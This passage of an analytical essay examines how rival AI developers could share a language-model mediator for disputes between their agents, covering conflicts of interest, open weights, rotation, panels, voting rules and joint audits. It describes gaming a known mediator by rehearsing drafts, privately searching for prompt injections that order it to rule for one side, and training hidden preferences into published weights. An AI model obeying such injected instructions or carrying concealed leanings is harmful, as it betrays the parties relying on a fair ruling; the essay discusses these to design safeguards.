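A developer with no financial stake in either side can still compete more directly with one than the other. If it and side A sell coding agents but side B doesn't, it gains when A's agents look careless. A single ruling won't affect the market, but a published record of wins and losses might.

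A developer that competes equally with both sides can still gain by harming both. When a mediator recommends prices, a developer that sells the same product gains customers if both sides charge too much. When a mediator rules on disputes, the developer gains if each ruling makes both agents look unreliable. Tilt would be zero in both cases, because it only measures how the mediator treats one side relative to the other. To detect this kind of harm, the sides have to compare the candidate with other models on joint results, such as the total value of the deals or the share of cases that end without an appeal.

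The developer also learns from mediation. It sees how two rivals' agents bargain, where they fail and what their principals would accept, and all of this could help it train its own agents. The sides can check each of these interests before they agree to a model:

| Possible interest | How the sides can check | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a side, or a side's shares in the developer | Company filings and a signed declaration covering both directions | Private deals that nobody declares |
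| Sales of computing or models to one side | Disclosure of contracts above an agreed size | Deals still under negotiation |
| Stronger competition with one side | The crossed test, with the agents swapping roles | Tilts too small for the number of cases |
| Gains when both sides do badly | Joint results compared with those under other models | Harm that the other models also cause |
| Use of the case files | A contract that bans training on them or keeping them | Breaches on servers the sides can't inspect |
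| Training on one side's outputs | How predictable the candidate finds each side's text | Anything, if the model is closed and gives no token probabilities |

A model can also have leanings that serve nobody's interest. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. All twelve were risk averse, but the degree varied enough between developers that the same choices would lead to materially different portfolios. A mediator asked to recommend either a fixed fee or a share of uncertain revenue faces a similar choice. If one side usually proposes the safe deal, a more risk-averse mediator will favour that side, whoever made the model.

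### What published weights give each side

Publishing a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, deals with several of these worries. Each side can keep the same file, and the maker can't alter or withdraw copies that others hold. A change like the one between two Claude versions, which altered 11 of the 99 Lemon rulings, could happen only if whoever ran the mediator replaced the file. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, partly because it came with no rollbacks.

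The sides can also test the model in private. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and sent no queries to Z.ai. Two sides could likewise test a model on their past disputes without revealing their concerns to its developer. During mediation, a host that both sides trust can run the model, so that neither side's lowest acceptable price reaches a competitor.

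To get the same mediator, both sides have to agree on the compression, settings and instructions as well as the weights. When CAISI tested Z.ai's model, it ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version. The model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

Open weights also show how close a ruling was. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score *u* and turns the scores into probabilities. If the ruling is a single token, "A" or "B", then

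ln(*P*(A) ÷ *P*(B)) = (*u*(A) − *u*(B)) ÷ *τ*

where *τ* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, a score gap of 0.4 means that A wins about 60 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster could read these scores directly from open-weight models, but they had to sample the closed ones repeatedly. One reading is enough only if the model rules at once. If it reasons at length first, each run can reach a different ruling, and testers have to sample it as well.

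The same scores can reveal a shared origin, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their own family. Awuni and colleagues measured this by running the first 400 characters of each answer through the judge and recording the probability it gave each token. The two sides could run their agents' old messages through a candidate in the same way. If the candidate gives A's messages much higher probabilities than B's, and unrelated models don't, it may have learned from A's model.

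Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can tie an outside developer's model to one of the sides. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises it as a possible explanation for the results of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If K3 was trained on a closed model's outputs, it would matter a great deal whether that model's developer was a party to the dispute.

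### What published weights don't give

Nobody can tell from a model's weights why it ruled as it did. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its scores would show how strongly it preferred one side, but not why. The mediator can write an explanation, but it may not match what produced the ruling.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't rule out a hidden preference. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model to show chosen levels of risk aversion, and it matched the targets closely. Two sides could use the same method to give their mediator a level of risk aversion that both accept. But a developer could also train in a preference for one side's agents before publishing, and nobody would see it by looking at the weights. The two sides would need a joint audit to find such a preference and to prove that the host runs the agreed weights.

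A developer outside the dispute may not be neutral. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly come from Chinese companies that want customers for their models, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. Investors evidently expect it to win business from larger developers.

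The American companies OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4, but both are likely to be parties to the dispute, in which case their models would not be outside models. OpenAI's model was also well behind the Chinese ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published scores of 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b and 151.6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on an index of general capability.

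The maker's interests matter less for an open-weight mediator than for a closed one. The maker never sees the files and can't respond to a particular case, so it could only favour a side by training in the preference beforehand. Moonshot has little reason to do that for disputes between two American companies' agents, but it might if one of the agents were Alibaba's. The sides should check for investments between Chinese companies as carefully as they would for American ones.

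### The rehearsal problem

If both sides know which open-weight model will rule, each can run a copy, feed it the arguments it expects from the other side and revise its own submission until the copy rules in its favour. Some of this is useful, because a side that keeps losing in rehearsal may settle, and one that finds a gap in its evidence can fill it. Rehearsal does harm when a revision changes the ruling without changing the merits of the case.

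Anyone with an account can rehearse against a public closed model too, but its developer can see the attempts and limit them. With open weights, a side can also read the scores the model gives to possible rulings. A side would need about 4,200 rulings on each draft to tell from rulings alone whether a revision raised its chance of winning from 40 to 43 per cent. It would need to read the scores only once for each draft, provided that the mediator rules immediately.

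How much a richer side gains depends on how much style matters to the mediator. Suppose that drafts of the same argument shift the score gap by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2, an invented figure. The best of *n* drafts then beats the average by 0.2 × *E*(*n*), where *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. In an evenly balanced case at a temperature of 1:

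| Drafts tested by A | Drafts tested by B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

B doesn't have to match A's budget, because each additional draft helps less. Testing 100 drafts removes about three-quarters of A's advantage and leaves 4 points. That would be acceptable on the 200-dollar cases in the earlier example, where a side could tolerate 7 points, but not on the 2,000-dollar cases, where the limit was 0.7.

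Equal test access is the simplest remedy. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, so in practice this means paying for the poorer side's tests. A private copy of K3 is expensive because its weights, at one byte per parameter, take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips. The poorer side could rent time on someone else's copy, but the host would see its drafts, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that some hosting companies may serve degraded versions. Using a host that both sides trust, with the same private testing allowance for each, avoids both problems.

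Another option is to keep the mediator's instructions secret until both sides have filed, which makes it harder to tailor a draft to them. But a single sentence in the instructions can create a preference, as the experiment that told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT showed, and neither side could check for such a sentence before filing. Secrecy also doesn't remove preferences that come from training, which are present in every copy of the model. A better version is to publish the rules that decide cases, such as who has to prove what, and hide only incidental choices like layout and the order of questions. Whoever writes the hidden part can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before filing and the text afterwards, so that both sides can confirm that it wasn't changed.

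The sides could also draw the mediator at random from a pool after both have filed. Each would then have to write for the average of the pool. If the pool has *k* models, and *r* is the correlation between the effects that a draft has on any two of them, the gain from rehearsal shrinks by a factor of

√(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*).

With four models whose preferences are uncorrelated, the factor is one half, and A's 8-point advantage from testing 1,000 drafts against B's 10 falls to about 4. If the correlation is 0.5, the advantage falls only to about 7. A pool helps most if its models differ, but the draw then decides more cases. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the composition of a panel altered 18.5 per cent of outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. Every model in the pool also has to pass the tests for tilt, so the sides pay for four rounds of testing. For small claims,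 subsidised test access is probably enough, and a pool is worth its cost only at higher stakes.

Rehearsal is more dangerous when a side uses it to perfect an attack. A submission can contain text that the mediator treats as an instruction, such as an order to rule for the claimant. CAISI tried this kind of attack on GLM-5.2 through e-mails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the public attacks succeeded. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. A side with its own copy could run such a search for weeks without anyone knowing.

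### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight mediator will usually be weaker than the best closed model, and perhaps weaker than the agents that argue before it. In Epoch AI's May figures, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In later work listed in its *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, depending on the length of the task.

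| What was measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Narrow cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months | UK AISI |
| Long cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 | about 7 months | UK AISI |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

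Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that describing the gap with a single number hides which capabilities lag. K3, for example, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models on cybersecurity.

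CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 vary just as much. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4 per cent, and three American closed models scored between 90.9 and 95.5. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* also reports a gap between open and closed models almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though poor hosting may account for some of that, according to the post. A new dispute resembles a private test because no model can have seen it in training.

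None of these tests measures the quality of rulings, but the effect of extra mistakes on a side's win rate can be calculated. If a side deserves to win a share *w* of its cases and the mediator decides a share *e* of all cases wrongly, at random, the side's win rate falls by (2*w* − 1) × *e*. For a side that deserves to win 70 per cent of its cases, an extra 5 percentage points of error lowers the win rate by 2 points. Graded answers implied that a model from the opponent's family would tilt results against that side by about 2.6 to 5 points, so the side would be slightly better off with the weaker outside model.

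A dispute over a refund, with a few messages and a payment log, is unlikely to need the newest model. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, one of the judges in the experiment on customer-service agents. Some models are still too weak to judge. Awuni and colleagues dropped Falcon 40B, an older open-weight model, as a judge because it declared a tie in 88.5 per cent of comparisons.

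For disputes about long technical records, a closed outside model that passes the checks on its developer's interests, or a human expert, is the safer choice. If an agent has rewritten a client's software, or broken into another company's network over thousands of steps, the mediator has to follow the kind of work on which open-weight models lag most. If the 36-point gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the software test carried over to rulings, the side with the better cases would lose about 15 points.

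A fixed copy also falls further behind over time. If it is five months behind the best closed models when the sides adopt it, it will be 17 months behind a year later, while the agents that argue before it will have moved to newer models. The sides should set an expiry date when they adopt a copy and test its successor before that date.

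## Sharing the role between developers, in turn or as a panel

Two developers that can't agree on an outside model can use both of their own models, so that one's bias may offset the other's. The models can take turns as mediator or decide every case together as a panel, usually with a third model to break ties.

### When turns cancel

Suppose A's model and B's model each tilt a case by *t* points towards their own side. If the models take turns mediating cases with the same stake, A gains *t* × stake in one case and loses the same amount in the next, so neither side expects a net gain over an even number of cases. The sides don't need to know *t*, as long as it is the same for both models.

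If A's model tilts toward A by *a* and B's tilts toward B by *b*, alternating leaves A with an average tilt of (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2. The family lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured in graded answers imply tilts of between about 2.6 and 6.3 points. Alternating between two models at those extremes would put one side ahead by an average of 1.9 points per case. Even a side that insists on gaining at least half as much as its rival could accept that on 200-dollar cases, but on 2,000-dollar cases the limit is 0.7 points.

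Cases also differ in stakes, so equal turns may not cancel out the tilt. Suppose nine cases are worth 200 dollars each and one is worth 2,000, and each model takes five turns and tilts 6.7 points toward its own side. If the large case falls in one of A's turns, A's model rules on 2,800 dollars and B's on 1,000. The tilt on the 1,800-dollar difference moves about 120 dollars from B to A. Over the ten cases, the mediator saves each side 140 dollars compared with human arbitration, so B would keep about 20 dollars of its saving and A would end up with about 260. At a tilt of 5 points, which is closer to what the average lift implies, B would lose 90 dollars of its saving instead of 120.

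### Steering a case to the right turn

When the order is fixed, both sides know whose model rules next. If B's model is next, A can file a small claim to use up that turn and then file the large one, so that A's model rules on it. B can do the same, so the large case goes to the model of whichever side files at the right moment.

A random draw after filing removes this advantage. A has a 56.7 per cent chance of winning a balanced case if its own model is drawn and a 43.3 per cent chance if B's is, which averages to 50 per cent, the same as with a neutral mediator. Once the sides know which model was drawn, A's claim in the 2,000-dollar case is worth either 1,134 or 866 dollars, and the unlucky side has a reason to withdraw and file again. A refiled case should therefore keep its original draw. A host that both sides trust could also keep the mediator's name secret until the ruling.

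The two sides can make the draw without trusting each other. Each picks a secret number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and A's model rules if the sum is even. A side that refuses to reveal its number loses the draw.

The draw can also correct for unequal tilts. If *a* and *b* are the sizes of the opposing tilts of A's and B's models, picking A's model with probability *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) makes the expected tilt zero. With tilts of 6.3 and 2.6, A's model would mediate about 29 per cent of cases. This method requires good estimates of both tilts, which take hundreds of test cases, and it rewards a developer whose model looks more neutral in testing than in use.

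A third option is to keep a running total of the dollars each model has ruled on and give the next case to the model with the smaller total. If the large case comes first, the other model then gets all nine small ones, and the imbalance is only 200 dollars. If the large case comes last, no small cases are left to balance it, and the side that gained could leave the arrangement before the next cases arrive.

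| Rule | Can A steer the large case? | B's loss if A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Yes, by timing its filings | about 120 dollars |
| Random draw after filing | No | none expected before the draw |
| Running total of stakes | Yes, but later cases repay it | 13 to 120 dollars, depending on what follows |

Another weakness of the running total is that the sides have to agree on what each case is worth. A 200-dollar claim may decide how they settle 500 similar ones, and only one side may know that. The random draw doesn't depend on stakes, so it is the better default.

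### Retaliation

A language model doesn't remember a case it lost last month unless someone gives it the record, but its developer remembers and can change the model or its instructions before the next turn. Each developer gains by raising its own model's tilt, whatever the other does, so rotation brings back the prisoner's dilemma that the mediator was supposed to solve. If both developers raise the tilt until each model always rules for its own side, the outcome of every case depends only on whose turn it is, which is no better than a coin toss.

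The threat of retaliation, which keeps players honest in many repeated games, works badly here because a side can't tell a tilted mediator from bad luck. A side that loses at least four of five balanced cases before its rival's model will probably suspect cheating, but a neutral model would produce that result 19 per cent of the time. Detecting a tilt of 5 points takes hundreds of cases, so a side that retaliated after a run of losses would mostly be punishing its rival for bad luck, and the rival would then have a real reason to retaliate.

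Rotation is therefore safest when both models are fixed copies that see no earlier rulings. Two closed models on their developers' own servers don't meet that condition, and each developer would also read the other side's secrets whenever its own model was the mediator.

### A three-member vote

In a panel, both sides' models rule on every case, so nobody gains from timing a filing. Take a balanced case. A's model votes for A with probability 0.56, B's model votes for A with probability 0.44, and a third model votes for A with probability *z*. A wins if both sides' models vote for it, or if they split and the third model votes for it:

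*P*(A wins) = 0.56 × 0.44 + *z* × (0.56 × 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.246 + 0.507*z*.

If the third member is neutral (*z* = 0.5), A wins 50 per cent of the time. If the third member leans 53 to 47 towards A, A wins 51.5 per cent. The leans of the two sides' models cancel out, and the third member casts the deciding vote in 50.7 per cent of balanced cases, so the panel keeps about half of that member's lean. The choice of third member therefore largely determines which side the panel favours.

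The calculation assumes that the three models vote independently. The 50 per cent figure holds without this assumption if the third member is even-handed whenever the other two split, because A's chance is then the average of 0.56 and 0.44 however often the sides' models agree. The other figures do depend on independence. If A's and B's models usually agree, the third member rarely gets to decide. If the third member tends to vote like A's model, it sides with A more often when the other two split. If it always voted like A's model, the panel would always reach the same decision as A's model, and A would win 56 per cent of the time.

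### How independent are the votes?

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, they found that a panel of smaller models from different families graded answers better than one large model, favoured its own families less and cost less than a seventh as much. This suggested that models from different companies correct each other's mistakes.

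Later work found that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models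 similar to themselves.

The loss can be put as a number of independent votes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4 judges.

| Study | Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
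| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The first row comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which asked the models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. In each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). People also share mistakes, but less often. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes.

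Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Their three strongest judges, from three different companies, made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, judges from different families were less correlated (0.34) than judges from the same family (0.53), so adding developers helped more than adding prompts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

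A panel sometimes beats its best member, but not always. Kohli's panel scored 72.0 per cent against 71.8 for the best judge on one dataset, but 77.7 against 84.2 on another. *SynthAVE*'s panel beat all of its members. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three strong judges averaged 92 per cent on general questions and their majority vote scored 93, but on safety questions the average was 71 and the majority scored only 68. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues compared panels with an average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. But to use the best judge, the two sides first have to identify it, which requires old disputes with rulings that both accept.

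Shared errors matter less to the sides than these figures suggest, because the studies count wrong answers, which hurt whichever side is in the right and are weak evidence of favouritism. Biases towards opposite sides still cancel out in a panel worth 1.4 votes. But the panel loses most of its protection against mistakes, so a unanimous ruling doesn't amount to three independent confirmations. On the 319 items where all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

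Correlation also affects how often the third member decides. Two judges that are each 92 per cent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56, would split on about one case in 15, compared with about one in seven if their errors were independent. The third member may therefore have no influence in most disputes. The cases that split the other two are likely to be close ones, where a small lean is enough to change the result.

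### Leans that every member shares

A panel can cancel out opposite biases, but it can also amplify a bias its members share. Suppose three models vote independently, and each sides with the company over the consumer in 55 per cent of balanced cases. The company then wins a majority 57.5 per cent of the time. With nine such models, it wins 62 per cent of the time. If the models always voted alike, the figure would stay at 55 per cent, so a real panel would fall somewhere in between.

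Kleros's article for Wolters Kluwer suggests that a panel might have dozens of models, and asks whether the law of large numbers could replace the right to challenge a biased one. It could do so only for biases that differ from model to model. If developer A's agents mostly act for companies, adding models that all favour companies helps A.

A high number of independent votes doesn't rule this out either. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure in which a subgroup of judges with a strong preference for one position pulled the majority to the wrong answer. As they made the failure more common, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the panel's rulings got worse. The sides therefore have to run the crossed test on the panel's rulings as well as on its members.

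A panel's membership affects its results even without tampering. The 18.5 per cent of outcomes that changed in the study by Awuni and colleagues came from panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 per cent of outcomes, depending on the family. All of these results come from grading answers, and some of the changes must be noise, because the judges often reversed themselves.

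### What judges from competing countries do

Winter sports have long used judging panels whose members come from the competing countries. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz found that judges gave athletes from their own country higher marks than the other judges did, and that this bias varied with the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the mark was. Testing a panel of mediator models on small cases could therefore understate its bias in large ones.

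Zitzewitz found that ski-jumping judges offset a colleague's national bias by scoring in the opposite direction, while figure-skating judges traded votes and formed blocs. He links the difference partly to who chose the judges. In ski jumping, a central body chose them, and biased judges were less likely to reach the Olympics. In figure skating, national federations chose them, and biased judges were more likely to. Each developer that supplies a model to a shared mediator panel is choosing a judge, as the federations did.

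With only two sides and one neutral member, there are no votes to trade. But if five developers share a pool, and each sits on the panel when others are in dispute, developer C's model could favour A this month and A's could favour C the next. Skating's governing body tried to stop judges from trading votes by hiding which judge gave which mark. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a judge from one's own country rose slightly afterwards. Anonymity makes it harder for judges to check that a partner kept a promise, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to spot bias, so a panel of models should show both sides how each member voted.

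### Choosing a voting rule

The sides can combine the rulings in several ways. A majority vote suits yes-or-no questions. If the dispute is about an amount, each member can award A a share of it, and the sides can take the average or the median (the middle award). Under recusal, the sides' own models step aside and the third member rules alone. The table shows how many points A would gain in a balanced case under each rule. Each side's model tilts by 6 points unless a column is labeled otherwise.

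| Rule | Third member leans 3 points towards A | Sides' models tilt by 6.3 (A's) and 2.6 (B's), third neutral | A's model always rules for A, third neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating turns, no third member | – | 1.9 | 22 |
| Majority vote | 1.5 | 1.9 | 22 |
| Average award | 1.0 | 1.2 | 15 |
| Median award | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recusal | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The median figures assume that each member's awards in balanced cases stay close to its usual lean. With more random variation, the median would partly reflect the other members' leans.

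A majority vote with a neutral third member gives the same result as alternating turns, and both are very vulnerable if one side, A, corrupts its own model. Averaging reduces the damage because A's model has only a third of the weight, but A still gains from every exaggeration. With awards of 1,200, 800 and 1,000 dollars, both the average and the median are 1,000. If A's model raises its award from 1,200 to 2,000, the average rises to about 1,267 and the median stays at 1,000.

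The median also has an advantage over recusal. Suppose someone corrupts the third member, and it awards A 90 per cent of the sum. If it rules alone, A gains 40 points. With the sides' models at 56 and 44, the median cannot exceed 56, so A gains at most 6. A majority vote offers at best half of that protection, since a third member that always votes for A gives A a 75 per cent chance of winning. For amounts, the median is the best of these rules. Jurors without a side of their own may not need the median. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged three models' scores because they agreed so closely that the median offered no clear advantage.

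On yes-or-no questions, the choice between recusal and a majority vote depends on which corruption worries the sides more. If they have tested the third member thoroughly and a host they trust runs a fixed copy, recusal is better, because it removes both sides' tilts and keeps their developers away from the files. If they trust the third member less than each other's models, a majority vote is safer. Recusal works only if the sides can find a third member both accept, which a later section discusses.

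More elaborate voting rules have helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues built a system that learns which rule to apply, and when they used it on eight new datasets, it chose a plain majority every time. They gained more by changing which models were on the panel. The errors of a strong closed model and an open-weight one had an average correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six strong ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 votes to 3.8. On general questions, though, the three strongest judges alone made fewer mistakes than the mixed panel.

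### Whether the members should confer

Panel members can rule separately, or they can read each other's reasons and try to agree. The research on this points in both directions.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model choose between two answers while another criticised the choice, for three rounds. They then changed something irrelevant in the prompt, such as the order of the answers or a sentence claiming that most people preferred one of them, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. When DeepSeek-V3 judged alone, its verdict stayed the same 82 per cent of the time after the order changed. This fell to 72 per cent after one round of debate with a copy of itself, and further rounds didn't restore it. All four types of bias they tested grew in the same way. A separate final judge, which read several independent verdicts and chose one or wrote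 its own, was about as consistent as a single judge, with a difference of no more than about two points.

The result is somewhat less bad for debate than it looks, because the researchers encouraged the critic to disagree. Their measure also counts any changed verdict, so a more random debate would score worse even if it were no more biased. When they gave the critic's role to a model altered to ignore the order of answers, consistency improved a little with each round. They didn't test same-family preference, and their models are from 2024 and early 2025.

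Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found that discussion improved the joint answers of models from different developers. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first gave separate estimates, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed. When they estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, the number they agreed on had a 16 per cent lower error than the average of their first estimates. Seeing each other's numbers without discussion helped less. The models also rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted for a talk and half rejected, and their agreed ratings matched the reviewers' decisions better than the averages did. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

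The setting probably explains much of the difference. The models in the disk task were all estimating the same true number, and none had a reason to resist agreement. A panel with both sides' models is more like the debate with a critic that has to disagree, and if the panel must reach agreement, a member that never changes its vote decides the outcome. I'd have each member record its vote before seeing the others'. If the sides also want discussion, the third member can read both models' reasons and then rule alone, which is close to the separate final judge that Ma and colleagues tested. The sides' models then act as advocates, and their bias matters less because the third member can allow for it.

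### Cost and delay

Rotation costs no more per case than a single mediator. In the earlier example, a mediator cost each side 1 dollar a case and human arbitration cost 15 dollars. A three-member panel at the same price per model would cost each side 3 dollars. That lowers the saving over arbitration from 14 dollars to 12, and the largest tilt a side can accept on 200-dollar cases from 7 points to 6. A panel of smaller models would cost less, as Verga and colleagues found, but the models have to be good enough for the case.

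The bigger cost comes from sending disagreements to a human. The rule is attractive because disagreement signals difficulty. Kohli's panel was right on 91 per cent of unanimous items and 63 per cent of the rest. Three judges as accurate and as correlated as the strongest ones in the study by Hossain and colleagues would disagree in about one case in ten. At 15 dollars for each human ruling, the average cost per side would be about 4.50 dollars. Cases that all three get wrong together would still not reach a human. Nine judges could cost more than sending every case to a human. Kohli's nine disagreed on 68 per cent of items, in a sample that included many on which people disagree. At that rate the models would cost 9 dollars and the human rulings another 10. Five judges gave 90 per cent of the independence that nine did.

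How long a panel takes depends mostly on whether its members confer. Members that vote separately can read the file at the same time, so the panel takes as long as its slowest member. A ten-round discussion among three models adds 30 messages, each of which must wait for the previous one. A disagreement that goes to a human takes as long as human arbitration normally does.

Separate votes also reduce the computation needed for testing. Once each member has ruled on the test cases, the sides can work out, without running the models again, what any voting rule would have decided and what would change if they dropped a member. If the members confer, the sides have to hold all the discussions again after every change to the panel. The sample size is still the number of cases, however many votes or repeated runs each case has. When Hossain and colleagues ignored this, one system looked significantly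 better in up to 28 per cent of comparisons where a count by case showed no significant difference.

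## Auditing one model jointly and proving that it is the one that runs

Two developers can also audit a single model together and let it decide every case. It could be an outside model, or even one developer's own if the audit satisfies the other. They need the audit to check for hidden preferences, and they also need proof that the host is running the audited file, since it could later load a different one.

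A joint audit includes the crossed test and adds things that neither side can arrange alone, such as access to the developer's records. It has seven steps:

1. Choose an auditor that neither side controls.
2. Agree on what the auditor may see: the model's outputs, its weights, or its training records as well.
3. Have the developer freeze the model and publish a fingerprint of it.
4. Let each side submit secret test cases.
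5. Write down the pass marks before anyone runs a test.
6. Decide what the auditor will publish.
7. Fix the date and the events that end the audit's validity.

The developer has to freeze the model before the cases arrive, because otherwise it could train the model on them.

### Choosing the auditor

Rivals have tested each other's models once in public. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, relaxed some safety filters to allow this, and published their findings on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) describes the other. Neither company tested for favouritism between companies, but the exercise showed how hard it is for a rival to test a model fairly.

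Anthropic ran its main tests in a text-only set-up built for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of transcripts. A Claude model also scored the conversations, usually without seeing which model it was scoring, but hiding names did little to reduce favouritism in the medical study. Even so, Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models overall. OpenAI's staff had built the company's test of conflicting instructions by searching for weaknesses in its own models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well and warned against close comparisons.

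In a joint audit, the candidate model's developer should therefore confirm that the test set-up suits it, and neither side's models should grade the results. The two companies also exchanged findings before publishing, which is worth copying because it reduces misunderstandings. Bowman and colleagues expect such coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much organising.

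An outside auditor avoids some of these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment by outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

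In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. These assessors all evaluate safety, as do the audits of company practices that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to make more rigorous. Checking a model for favouritism would need a separate mandate.

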